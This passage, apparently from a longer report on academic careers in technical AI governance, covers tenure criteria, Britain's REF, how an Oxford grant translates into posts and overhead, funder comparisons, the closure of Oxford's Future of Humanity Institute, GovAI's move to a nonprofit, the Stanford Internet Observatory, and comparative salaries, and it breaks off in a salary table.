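The same study found that papers citing only their own discipline were about 18 percentage points more likely to end up in the least-cited quarter than papers with even a little outside influence. After their doctorates, the most interdisciplinary researchers tended to become less so, while the more disciplinary ones tended to become broader.

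The cautious strategy for a hybrid researcher is therefore to establish themselves in one discipline first and do more governance work later. This would probably help with tenure, but it would also take some of the most technically able people away from governance for a decade, and AI may change too fast for that to be acceptable.

### Should universities change the standards?

Many people think tenure criteria are too narrow. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Universities Take Promising Steps to Reward Research that Benefits Society* (2023) describes growing momentum for reform. It also criticizes universities for focusing on citations and publications and giving professors too little credit for their effects on policy. Research funders with a stake in research being used commissioned the work, so it is better evidence that reform is happening than that reform works.

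Some departments have already changed their rules. In sociology, UC Santa Cruz's *Guidance on Engaged Scholarship in Promotion and Tenure Files* (2023) recognizes work with public agencies and government boards as engaged scholarship. A similar rule in a computer science department would make it easier to defend a year spent helping a regulator design tests.

However, disciplinary standards have advantages. Officials often need an answer within weeks and may not be able to tell whether a technical report is right. Specialist reviewers are more likely to notice a security flaw in a monitoring scheme. If a department gave full credit for every report that a government used, it would reward some bad reports.

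A professor who needs a regulator to adopt their proposal before the tenure vote may also be less independent, because they have a reason to propose something the regulator will like. Academic publications depend less on official approval, so professors can more safely write that a popular policy won't work. Assistant professors don't yet have tenure to protect that freedom.

The Evans School's rule seems like a sensible compromise. It requires academic work that other experts can check and gives extra credit for influence on policy. A computer science department could adopt the same rule without lowering its technical standards. The rule would do little for someone who mostly writes reports, but it would help a researcher who has a solid set of papers and did policy work when they might have written a few more.

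### Britain's Research Excellence Framework

British universities have another reason to care about policy influence. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a national assessment of university research that helps decide how about £2 billion of public money is shared out each year. Expert panels last completed it in 2021, and the next round is due in 2029. REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions for the 2029 Research Excellence Framework* (2025) sets out three parts:

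- Research outputs, such as papers and datasets, are worth 55% of the score.
- Engagement and impact, which panels judge from case studies, is worth 25%.
- Strategy, people and research environment is worth 20%.

Impact was worth 20% in the first REF and rose to 25% in 2021, according to NCCPE's *Research Excellence Framework*. The REF team confirmed the current weights in December 2025, when REF 2029 resumed after a pause the science minister announced in September.

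A department with the equivalent of 30 full-time researchers has to submit 75 outputs and three case studies. Each output is worth about 0.7% of the total score and each case study about 8.3%, so one case study counts for as much as 11 outputs. This gives a head of department good reason to support a researcher whose work might change the law.

The definition of impact in the REF 2029 (2025) rules suits AI governance well because it includes effects on public policy and the prevention of harm. Expert advice to a government can qualify if it draws on the department's research. A secondment could therefore lead to a case study, whereas an American committee might record it as service. The university needs outside evidence, for example from the officials who used the research. This again raises the problem of independence, since a ministry may be less willing to help a researcher who embarrassed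 it.

Panels only count impact that has already happened, which for this round means by 31 July 2028. A method for verifying a treaty that nobody has signed might have trouble qualifying, though it could qualify if it has actually changed how officials understand the problem.

The rules for outputs are also fairly generous. REF 2029 (2025) allows software, datasets, policy analyses and, if the sponsor agrees, confidential reports. A paper with 27 authors counts as one full output, although the university may have to show that its own author made a significant contribution. The REF has 34 disciplinary panels, so a hybrid paper still needs to impress specialists. But a university can submit the same paper to two panels, such as computer science and politics, if it fits both. Each panel then scores it separately, which an American tenure candidate in one department can't ask for.

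All of this benefits the department more directly than the researcher. The REF doesn't decide promotions, and each university has its own criteria for them. The University of Oxford encourages researchers to engage with policymakers partly because the results can become REF case studies and bring in money, but this encouragement isn't a promise of a permanent job. A department that needs three case studies also can't submit a fourth, so its second or third expert on AI policy may be worth much less to it than the first.

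Timing is also a problem for people on short contracts. If Oxford's new verification researchers start in early 2027, they will have about 18 months to influence policy before the deadline for impact. Their two-year contracts will end in early 2029, but the results aren't due until that December and won't affect funding until the 2030–31 academic year. Any case study based on their research at Oxford will stay with Oxford, even if they move to another university.

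## How do grants decide which posts exist and how long they last?

A grant's purpose determines who a center can hire, and its end date usually limits how long it can promise to employ them. Oxford's technical AI governance program began with a four-year grant from an American funder. Four years is enough for two rounds of two-year postdocs, but slightly too short for a four-year doctorate that starts in October. A British charity gave Cambridge about the same amount per year for ten years, but even a grant that long doesn't create permanent posts by itself.

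### What one Oxford grant could buy

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, an American organization that advises wealthy donors, recommended a four-year grant of £4,251,555 to Oxford. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, says the grant is to create a technical program for postgraduates, postdocs and visiting faculty (*University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, 2025). Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that November (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

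The grant record doesn't divide the money between posts, so the following figures are an illustration. Someone in the middle of the pay range for Oxford's junior verification job would earn £44,439. Oxford would also have to pay:

- £5,916 in National Insurance, a payroll tax, at 15% of salary above £5,000
- £6,444 in pension contributions, at 14.5% of salary
- £222 for the apprenticeship levy, at 0.5% of salary

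The tax and pension rates come from the University of Oxford's budget assumptions for 2026–27, and the levy comes from its *Salary Scales*. In total, a postdoc costs about £57,000 a year. If Oxford spent the whole grant on postdocs, it could employ 18 for four years.

But the funder lets universities charge up to 10% of direct costs as overhead. If Oxford charges the full amount, £3.87 million is left, enough for just under 17 postdocs.

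Staff also get more expensive. Oxford's researchers normally move up a step on the pay scale each year, so a postdoc who starts at the bottom of Grade 7 costs £50,501 in the first year and £54,882 in the fourth on the 2025 scale. The scale also rises, by 2% in August 2026 according to the University of Oxford's *Pay awards*. If it rises by a similar amount every year, the fourth year would cost about 15% more than the first.

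Doctoral students can cost more than postdocs. The University of Oxford (2026) estimates that a studentship starting in 2029 will cost £268,340 over four years, while the postdoc above would cost £228,000 at today's prices. The studentship figure includes £124,186 in fees, which seems to assume an overseas student. The University of Oxford's *DPhil in Engineering Science* (2024) lists 2025–26 fees of £33,370 a year for overseas students and £10,070 for home students, so three years of fees for a British student would be about £70,000 lower.

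If Oxford charged the full overhead and used the grant to fund eight overseas students at the 2029 prices, it would have £1.72 million left, enough for seven or eight postdocs at a time. The program also has to pay for computing, conferences, visiting faculty and administrators, so a grant that could in theory employ 18 postdocs might support eight students and perhaps half a dozen postdocs.

### What the end date does to contracts

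If the four-year grant began in March 2025, a two-year post has to start by March 2027 to finish before the grant does. Anyone Oxford hired on this grant after that would need a shorter contract or special permission. Oxford's two new verification researchers would just fit if they start early in 2027. The Oxford Martin School says a grant pays for their project but doesn't say which grant.

A four-year doctorate doesn't fit within the grant. Oxford's doctoral students start in October, so even one who started in 2025 would need money until autumn 2029, after the grant's likely end. The studentship that AIMS CDT advertised for October 2026 runs until 2030, about 18 months after the grant is likely to end. AIMS is a publicly funded training center, so it may be covering some of the cost.

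Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* says that a university must have spent or "formally committed" the money by the grant's end date, and that a signed agreement counts as a commitment. If a studentship outlasts the grant, Oxford could therefore probably commit the money for the last years before the grant ends. It can also ask for an extension, but that usually brings more time without more money, so Oxford would still have to spend less on something else to cover the student's stipend.

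A grant's end date doesn't explain every short contract. If Oxford's one-year interpretability job starts in January 2027, the March 2025 grant will still have more than two years left. The initiative may be paying for this post with other money, or it may want to see how the project goes before committing to a longer contract.

Some contracts have a fixed end date instead of a fixed length. The University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026) advertises a post in an engineering lab, testing groups of AI agents for problems such as secret communication and collusion. It says that Open Philanthropy funds the post and that the contract ends on 31 December 2027 unless the lab finds more money. Applications closed on 2 March 2026. A postdoc who started on 1 June would have 19 months, and any delay for a visa or notice period would shorten the job.

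The Oxford Internet Institute left more room for delay in its 40-month post on foundation models. If the researcher started on time in October 2025, the contract would end in January 2029, five months before the funding ran out.

A center also has to replace a grant well before it ends. If several of the initiative's contracts finish in early 2029, it will need to know by about mid-2028 whether it can keep those people. Sensible researchers will start applying elsewhere around then, and the best of them may have accepted other jobs before any new grant is awarded.

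Alternatively, a university can employ people across many grants. The University of Oxford's *Senior Research Software Engineer* describes an "open-ended, externally-funded" job in a group of software engineers who work with research teams. When one project ends, the group can move an engineer to another, so the job depends on outside money but not on a single grant. This would suit someone who builds monitoring tools or runs tests for several projects. It would suit a researcher with their own agenda less well, because the group has to take the work that is funded.

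### Who pays the overhead

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* sets the 10% limit for universities, which the funder calls "non-negotiable". The funder typically allows other organizations 15%, so a think tank could charge more overhead than Oxford for the same project. If Oxford's actual overhead were 50% of direct costs, the university would have to cover about £1.5 million from other income over the four years.

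The limit is fairly normal for a foundation. A list from Carnegie Mellon University shows that the Gates Foundation pays US universities up to 10% and the Ford Foundation 20%, while a few local foundations pay nothing.

In Britain, universities calculate a project's "full economic cost", which includes buildings, administration and a margin for future investment. UKRI normally pays 80% of it, but universities recover only about 70% on average, according to the Innovation and Research Caucus' *Understanding Low Levels of FEC Cost Recovery on UKRI grants*. The Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026) compares funders in England and Northern Ireland:

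| Source of research money | Share of full cost recovered, 2024–25 |
|---|---|
| Government departments other than research councils | 78.3% |
| Industry, including overseas charities | 76.5% |
| Research councils | 69.8% |
| UK charities | 55.8% |
| Training of doctoral students | 44.2% |

These figures include American foundations under "industry", along with companies, which can afford to pay more. The 76.5% is therefore probably higher than what Oxford recovers on a grant with a 10% limit.

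Universities in England and Northern Ireland lost £5.5 billion on research that year. They made a surplus of £3.6 billion on teaching that isn't publicly funded, mostly teaching overseas students, and this surplus helps to pay for research. Master's students in unrelated subjects may therefore be subsidizing an AI governance center. The subsidy isn't very secure, because the number of overseas students on taught postgraduate courses fell by 14.7% in 2024–25.

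Overseas doctoral students may also make a grant more attractive to a university, because their fees don't count towards the 10% limit if the funder treats fees as a direct cost. At Oxford's estimated prices, eight overseas students would bring in nearly £1 million in fees. On average, universities recover less than half the cost of training doctoral students, but that average includes many who pay the much lower home fee.

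The British government covers part of the shortfall on some grants. Research England's *2026 to 2027 grant data tables* show £37.3 million for Oxford to support research that charities fund, and £24.8 million linked to research for businesses. The charity support depends mostly on grants from UK charities, so an American foundation's grant may bring Oxford none of it.

Overhead rules can also affect what kind of post a university prefers. In Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and its engineering school, someone has to make up the overhead shortfall on many grants from nonprofits, though fellowships and early-career awards can be exempt (Harvard FAS, *Indirect Costs*). A computer science professor who wins foundation money to hire a postdoc may therefore have to find extra money for overhead, while a postdoc with their own fellowship may not cause that problem. A hybrid researcher who can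 win a fellowship should find it easier to get a host.

### How the other funders compare

| Funder | Example | Size | Length | Average per year | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Oxford's technical program | £4.25 million | 4 years | £1.06 million | Technical analysis that supports AI governance |
| Leverhulme Trust | Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre | £10 million | 10 years | £1 million | The opportunities and challenges of AI |
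| UKRI | Turing AI Global Fellowship | Up to £4.5 million | Up to 5 years | About £0.9 million | Research that advances AI itself |

The annual amounts are very similar, although £1 million was worth considerably more in 2015, when the Leverhulme Trust made its grant. The grants differ more in how long the money lasts and what researchers can do with it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran Cambridge's existential risk center and helped develop the proposal, hoped that ten years of funding would let talented people expect "lasting careers" in the field. He expected the funding to create about ten postdoc positions across Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*).

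He also thought the research posts would probably begin in April 2017, 16 months after the announcement, because the center first had to find an executive director. That delay would use up a third of a four-year grant but only about an eighth of a ten-year one. A long grant also lets a center offer a second contract to someone who does well, without asking the funder first.

A ten-year grant doesn't oblige a university to create permanent posts. An undated list from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy names 13 members of the Leverhulme Centre. Only two are assistant professors, and they may hold those posts elsewhere. Nearly all the others have titles such as research associate or research fellow. The centre's ten years of funding must be over or nearly over by now, which may partly explain why its recent jobs have been short and been paid for from other sources.

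UKRI's Turing AI Global Fellowships are closer to a faculty job. Each fellow must become a lecturer or equivalent at a British university, which must offer a substantial support package. The money can pay for a team from several disciplines. UKRI wanted only about five fellows, all from outside the UK. Each university could submit two applications and needed at least £25 million of active funding for AI research, which ruled out most smaller universities.

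The scheme's limits on subject matter are a harder problem for hybrid researchers. UKRI rejects projects that apply existing AI methods without producing new techniques or theory. A new machine learning method for detecting undeclared training might qualify. The device that fingerprints a data centre's traffic probably wouldn't, because its advances are mainly in hardware security, even though it could be more useful to an inspector. A researcher whose best idea is a treaty design that existing technology can support would not be funded.

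Ordinary research council grants are smaller. The average rose from £480,000 in 2010 to £730,000 in 2019, according to UKRI. That could pay for a professor's project with a couple of postdocs, but not for a center. The UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants, launched in 2024, were smaller still, at up to £200,000 each. That would pay for about three postdocs for a year if none of the money went on overhead. A grant of that size suits a project with a quick result, such as a new test for AI agents. Paying for a doctorate would use up most of it.

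Companies can pay universities well, may provide computing power or access to models, and fund some academic posts. Philip Torr, a professor in Oxford's technical program, holds a chair named partly after the self-driving car company Five AI. But company money is awkward for governance research, because a researcher who tests whether an AI company could cheat a monitoring device shouldn't need that company to renew the grant. An unconditional gift to the university would be safer than a contract for a particular study, though the researcher might still hesitate to upset the donor.

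### Federal money in the United States

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a major funder of computer science, so changes to its rules affect the departments that train and hire many hybrid researchers. NSF (2025) announced that it would pay universities no more than 15% overhead on new grants from 5 May 2025. Universities sued, and a federal judge struck down the cap that June.

The cap that universities sued over would have cut the overhead on a $100,000 researcher from $50,000 to $15,000 at a university that normally charged 50%. It could also affect privately funded centers, because a university that loses federal overhead has less to spend on subsidizing foundation grants and may start refusing those that pay only 10% overhead.

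Harvard, MIT and Stanford all restricted hiring in early 2025 while they waited to see how much federal money they would lose. The restrictions clearly had exceptions, because all three have since advertised posts in AI governance or related subjects, and Harvard hired Stephen Casper. A freeze usually harms jobs funded from the core budget most, because a researcher with their own grant costs the university much less. If that holds here, the restrictions make hybrid researchers even more dependent on short grants.

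### Do interdisciplinary proposals do worse?

The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have asked different questions. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analyzed 18,476 proposals to one Australian Research Council program over five years. Applicants had to list each proposal's fields, and the researchers measured how far apart those fields were. Proposals that combined more distant fields were less likely to be funded, even after controlling for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of university.

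That evidence suggests that a proposal combining hardware security with international law would struggle to get funded. But the study can't show whether reviewers were biased against interdisciplinary proposals or whether those proposals were weaker.

*Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results. It compares interdisciplinary researchers with similar specialists, using data on 44,419 grants that British research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. The interdisciplinary researchers' papers had less impact at first, but the researchers eventually won more grants and more money.

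Both findings could be true, since an interdisciplinary researcher might lose more competitions early on and do better later, once they have a reputation and collaborators in several fields. The British study also covered only people who had won grants, so it leaves out those who gave up after their first few rejections. A researcher in technical AI governance would need to stay in a university long enough to reach that later stage, but a postdoc on a two-year contract may have time for only one serious application, and often can't be the principal investigator on it.

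A strong argument for grants like Oxford's is that a program dedicated to funding technical AI governance doesn't make its students and postdocs compete with specialists in machine learning or law for the same money. But that protection ends with the grant, when they have to apply to funders who may see the field very differently.

### Depending on one donor

A large donor could end up deciding what researchers study. Coefficient Giving made the Oxford grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. That focus suits research on verifying an international agreement, but is less suited to research on bias in government systems, like that done by Stanford's RegLab. If one donor pays for most of the jobs in a new field, young researchers will learn to work on the problems that the donor considers important. Some may also avoid criticizing the donor's views, even if nobody asks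 them to.

Another concern is that readers may not learn who funded the research. Coefficient Giving tells researchers to follow their field's rules on disclosing its support, but adds that leaving its name out is "fine". Many journals would require disclosure anyway, but a government that receives a policy report has as much reason as a journal to know who paid for it.

The usual reply is that nobody else offered to pay. TSG Lab's advice to applicants suggests that Oxford has few other ways to fund such research in full. Without the grant, some of the researchers would probably work on ordinary machine learning, perhaps for an AI company.

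Oxford also seems to have considerable freedom within the grant. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it ran its own process to choose the most important problems, and students who apply directly can propose their own projects. Coefficient Giving expects a university to contact its program officer before making major changes to a grant's activities, but many funders do the same.

The reply is a convincing reason to accept the money, but it does less to ease concern about the field as a whole, because a program can do excellent work on its chosen problems while nobody pays for research on the others. Public funders could correct some of that imbalance, but UKRI's Turing fellowships are a poor way to do so because UKRI insists that they advance AI itself.

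Relying on one donor is also a practical risk. Coefficient Giving pays for the engineering lab's postdoc as well as the technical program, and Open Philanthropy lists another $264,666 for an AI cybersecurity project at Oxford. If the funder lost interest in AI, several groups at the university could run out of money at about the same time and would then compete for whatever funding was left.

Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, is itself trying to rely less on Good Ventures. In a press release, it describes a shift from mainly one philanthropic partner to several (Coefficient Giving, 2025). That should make its grants more secure if Moskovitz and Tuna change their priorities. But it will do less to broaden the research agenda if the same program officers recommend where the new donors' money goes.

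A center could protect itself better by getting some of its money from a public funder and some from teaching, but each source has its own rules, and someone has to write the applications and teach the course. Funding also doesn't guarantee that a center will survive. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute while the institute still had an unspent grant.

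## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute, and what does that show about centers?

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in April 2024, after years of conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy, the department that housed it. FHI had plenty of grant money but could rarely get permission to hire. Its former staff mostly blame the faculty's administration, and some of them also blame FHI's own management. Oxford has said very little about the closure. The case suggests that a center needs a host willing and able to employ its staff, and that a large grant can't make up for a bad relationship with that host.

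### From four people to about 40

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study the long-term future of humanity, including threats to its survival. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, funded it for three years through what is now the Oxford Martin School. FHI at first had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, according to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). The report is the main insider history of FHI, where Anders Sandberg worked from January 2006 until it closed.

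The philosophy faculty suited FHI in its early years. Bostrom had come to Oxford as a postdoc in the faculty, and FHI's first major project was about the ethics of human enhancement. But around 2011 FHI began to concentrate on AI and hired two technical AI safety researchers. It later added teams on AI governance and biological risks, and paid for doctorates in subjects from law and engineering to zoology.

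FHI's income grew even faster than its range of subjects. The Martin School provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million in a single grant, then the largest donation in the faculty's history.

Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. By then it was larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, according to Tom Ough's 2024 article in the magazine Asterisk, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

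### Why FHI struggled to hire

Sandberg recalls that senior appointments were "nearly impossible" to arrange for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. FHI also found it very hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, usually a postdoc at an elite university, so a self-taught machine learning engineer would have had little chance.

Bostrom told Ough that the philosophers would appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and, 40 years later, replace that person with another specialist in the same subject. FHI wanted to hire quickly and change subjects when a new problem seemed more important.

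Much of the £13.3 million was never spent. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments and, later, to the freezes it imposed. A junior postdoc at Oxford now costs about £57,000 a year, so the whole grant would pay for more than 200 years of a junior postdoc's work.

Even small grants could take a lot of administrative work. Getting one into FHI's faculty account took 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes per email, that is more than 15 hours of work. The administrator who handled the emails, posting as carrickflynn on an effective altruism forum, says the number is not an exaggeration. In the same post, the administrator warns against admiring the extreme hours that FHI's support staff worked, because those hours damaged some staff members' health and family lives.

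FHI's own employment policy added to the workload. It gave researchers contracts of two or three years because, in Sandberg's view, dismissing anyone at Oxford is practically impossible. Short contracts let FHI risk hiring unusual candidates and then part with those who didn't suit it. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of its hires.

Suppose all 40 staff had two-year contracts with evenly spread start dates, so that 20 contracts ended each year. If six of those 20 people stayed on, FHI would have to recruit 14 more to stay the same size. That would be a lot of adverts, interview panels and visas for a philosophy faculty's office to handle. If hiring stopped and six people still stayed on each year, FHI would shrink from 40 people to 26 after one year and 12 after two.

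FHI's contracts varied, but the institute shrank quickly once hiring stopped. In a personal blog post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg admits that the short contracts were bad for people's careers and "really bit us once we could not hire".

### The freeze and the closure

According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The two sides sometimes negotiated exceptions, but by June 2022 FHI's headcount was back to its 2017 level.

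Oxford's procedures also stopped FHI from using outside help. Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered to fund the extension, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers. The larger project never happened. A technical governance center could easily need the same kind of help, for example to build a monitoring tool in a few months.

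FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was badly received. Although a donor can stop funding a university, it can't make a department approve a contract.

The staff also considered moving the institute to one of Oxford's colleges, to the Faculty of Physics, or out of the university. Another idea was to appoint a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. None of these plans succeeded, partly because the staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. Some suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics, but Ough reports no proof of this.

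In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. During the suspension, FHI's staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but the university would discuss this only with the director, Bostrom.

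Late that year, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

### What FHI did wrong

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before he ran Cambridge's existential risk center, wrote in a comment that Ough quotes that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail when the university wanted them to use Outlook, and traveled without completing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly charges. These offenses were minor, but someone in the faculty had to deal with each one.

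By all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the philosophers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who led FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt hadn't sent it there. Bostrom thinks it set FHI's administrative progress back by about a year.

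*The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports that when FHI's staff listed threats to the institute in 2019, many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. They therefore had about a year to repair the relationship with Oxford before the freeze began. Sandberg concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

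The two sides also valued different kinds of work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophers cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. To win grants early on, FHI had to publish work that other academics would recognize. Once donors gave it money with fewer conditions, it had less reason to publish such work.

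Former staff still disagree about how to divide the blame. The administrator who sent the 308 emails believes Oxford killed FHI, but also thinks Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism should be taken seriously.

### How Oxford explained its decision

A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Ough sent Oxford detailed questions and got the same short statement. The faculty's chair, Chris Timpson, declined to comment.

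Bostrom told Ough that the university had said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and that the decision had nothing to do with the email. Oxford has not contradicted this.

The evidence is one-sided. Sandberg warns that the final report is neither complete nor unbiased, and most of the people Ough names as sources on the conflict had worked at FHI. A faculty administrator who had to process FHI's contracts might describe the conflict very differently.

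Oxford's reason is plausible. A small department's office was trying to run an organization larger than the department, which would explain the slow grants and the faculty's wish to stop taking on more staff. But it doesn't explain why Oxford closed FHI instead of moving it to a part of the university with more administrators. Bad relations or doubts about FHI probably contributed to that decision.

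Within four months of closing the institute, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with different staff and more emphasis on classical philosophy. Opposition to AI research therefore seems unlikely to have been the main reason for the closure.

The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similar questions within the same faculty, outlasted FHI. Ough describes its work as more recognizably academic. According to Open Philanthropy, it also received some of its operating money through an outside charity, which may have spared Oxford some paperwork. But the institute's *History of GPI* records that it lasted only from 2018 to 2025. Its more conventional approach to research did not make it permanent, though it may have closed for quite different reasons.

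### Why the Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford

FHI's largest team had left three years before the closure. The political scientist Allan Dafoe set it up in 2017 as the Governance of AI Program. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and an independent nonprofit in 2021.

Sandberg says the team left to escape restrictions that the philosophy faculty's administration imposed. GovAI gave a more specific reason in its announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford said he could not hold both posts, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his doing so.

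Both explanations could be true. GovAI had already considered setting up a nonprofit, which it expected would involve much less administration and allow a wider range of activities. Most of its members were already at other universities, companies and think tanks, so being at Oxford mattered less to them than to FHI's core staff.

GovAI could now hire without the philosophy faculty's approval, and it kept its main funder. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2,537,600 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The money went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, instead of the university, so the funder evidently didn't think that good governance research had to happen inside a university.

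In return, GovAI gave up its status as an Oxford center. It presumably also lost the ability to offer new researchers an Oxford post, which matters to those who may want an academic job later. It did not become fully independent at once either. According to GovAI's conflict-of-interest policy, the trustees of another organization, Effective Ventures, had authority over it while it waited to register as a charity.

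GovAI's departure from Oxford also raised a question about its independence, because Dafoe was going to co-lead it while working for DeepMind, whose parent company could gain or lose a lot from AI regulation. A reader of the announcement objected that this was a severe conflict of interest for an organization that studies regulation. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the decisions it affected. It also wanted a board on which none of industry, policy or academia would have a majority.

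Oxford hasn't explained why it refused the dual appointment, but the same conflict would have been a good reason. A university normally has rules about outside jobs before a center opens, while GovAI was still working out its rules when it announced that it was leaving.

Cooperation continued after the split. Robert Trager co-directs Oxford's present AI governance center, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and also leads GovAI's work on international governance, according to the initiative's page *Robert Trager*. The initiative also lists Ben Garfinkel, who worked on AI governance at FHI and was due to help run the new nonprofit, as a postdoctoral researcher. Oxford evidently allows some researchers to combine a university post with work for a nonprofit, even though it would not let Dafoe combine one with a job at DeepMind.

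### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory got into trouble for a different reason. Its main opponents were outside the university. Its team of eight studied the abuse of social media, including false claims about elections.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, left in November 2023. In June 2024 its research director, Renée DiResta, left after Stanford decided not to renew her contract. Another person's contract expired that month, and others learned that they should look for jobs elsewhere, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. Platformer's sources thought that some of the team might find other work at Stanford and that the university might keep the observatory's name, but the lab would do no more research on elections.

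House Republicans had attacked the lab's reports on misinformation and elections. Michigan Public (2024) describes a sustained right-wing campaign against research on online falsehoods. Stanford said in a statement, quoted by the journalist Hannah Nightingale, that it was deeply concerned about lawsuits and congressional investigations that "chill freedom of inquiry".

The lab's critics believed it had suppressed lawful speech. Public's *Victory! Stanford Shuts Down Censorship Operation* accused it of leading a mass censorship effort for the US government and celebrated the departure of Stamos and DiResta.

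The lab's supporters and critics disagree about whether it deserved the attacks, but both connect them with its decline. In its statement, Stanford complained about outside pressure but did not explain its own choices. It could have renewed DiResta's contract, but it may have worried about legal costs or further investigations, or the lab may have been short of money.

FHI's experience suggests that a center should maintain a good relationship with its host university. But that would not have been enough at Stanford, which publicly defended the research and still let contracts lapse. At both universities, fixed-term contracts made it easy to wind a center down, because managers could wait for the contracts to end without removing anyone from a permanent post.

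AI governance researchers could face similar attacks because their findings may affect large companies and national policy. Politicians would struggle to get a tenured lab director dismissed, but the lab's postdocs would be almost as exposed as the observatory's staff.

### Where Oxford's AI governance center sits now

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School, and no single department hosts it. FHI was also part of the school's network, and the school paid for its early work, but the Faculty of Philosophy controlled its appointments. The initiative avoids the worst of FHI's hiring problems because no single discipline has to accept every candidate.

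The initiative and its host also seem to agree about what counts as good work. Sandberg remembers that the Oxford Martin School expected researchers to explain how their findings could change the world, and that it gladly supported their policy work. Its *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* promotes the initiative's advice to decision-makers and its training of people for careers in government and industry. The philosophy faculty might have seen both as distractions from publishing papers.

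Size is also less of a problem, because the school is big enough for the initiative to grow considerably without outgrowing it. The initiative has two directors, so if one left or had to step aside, the other could still speak to the university on behalf of the staff, which nobody at FHI could do during Bostrom's suspension.

The initiative still has to follow Oxford's rules on pay, recruitment and grants, and there is no public evidence that the school processes grants faster than the Faculty of Philosophy did. One donor pays for much of its technical program. Its researchers have short contracts, so a hiring freeze would shrink the initiative about as quickly as one shrank FHI.

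The initiative also has more relationships to maintain than FHI did. Engineering and computer science admit its doctoral students, so a quarrel with either department could disrupt the technical program, though the initiative could probably get some of what it needed from the other. FHI had no such alternative once the Faculty of Philosophy stopped approving its contracts.

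## Why do hybrid researchers leave universities, and why do some stay?

Hybrid researchers can usually earn much more outside universities. Studies of AI researchers in general find that most who leave do so early in their careers, before they have a permanent post. Some leave to get computing power and access to unreleased models. The best reason to stay is the security and independence of a permanent post, but few people in technical AI governance have one. Nobody appears to have counted how many hybrid researchers leave.

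### What comparable jobs pay

Oxford's senior AI verification post, which closed in November 2026, is for someone who can do independent research but doesn't run a team. Three employers in London have advertised jobs at roughly that level.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models. Its June 2026 advert for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* sought people to keep those tests reliable when a model can detect that it is being tested. GovAI, the nonprofit that left Oxford in 2021, has a *Research Fellow* post for people with substantial research experience in any relevant field, including technical governance. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job, listed in June 2026, is further from governance. It is mainly about AI safety, though some of the experiments inform the company's own policy on dangerous models.

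| Employer | City | Salary | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (senior verification post) | Oxford | £50,067–£59,396 | 2 years |
| AI Security Institute | London | £85,000–£95,000 | Not stated |
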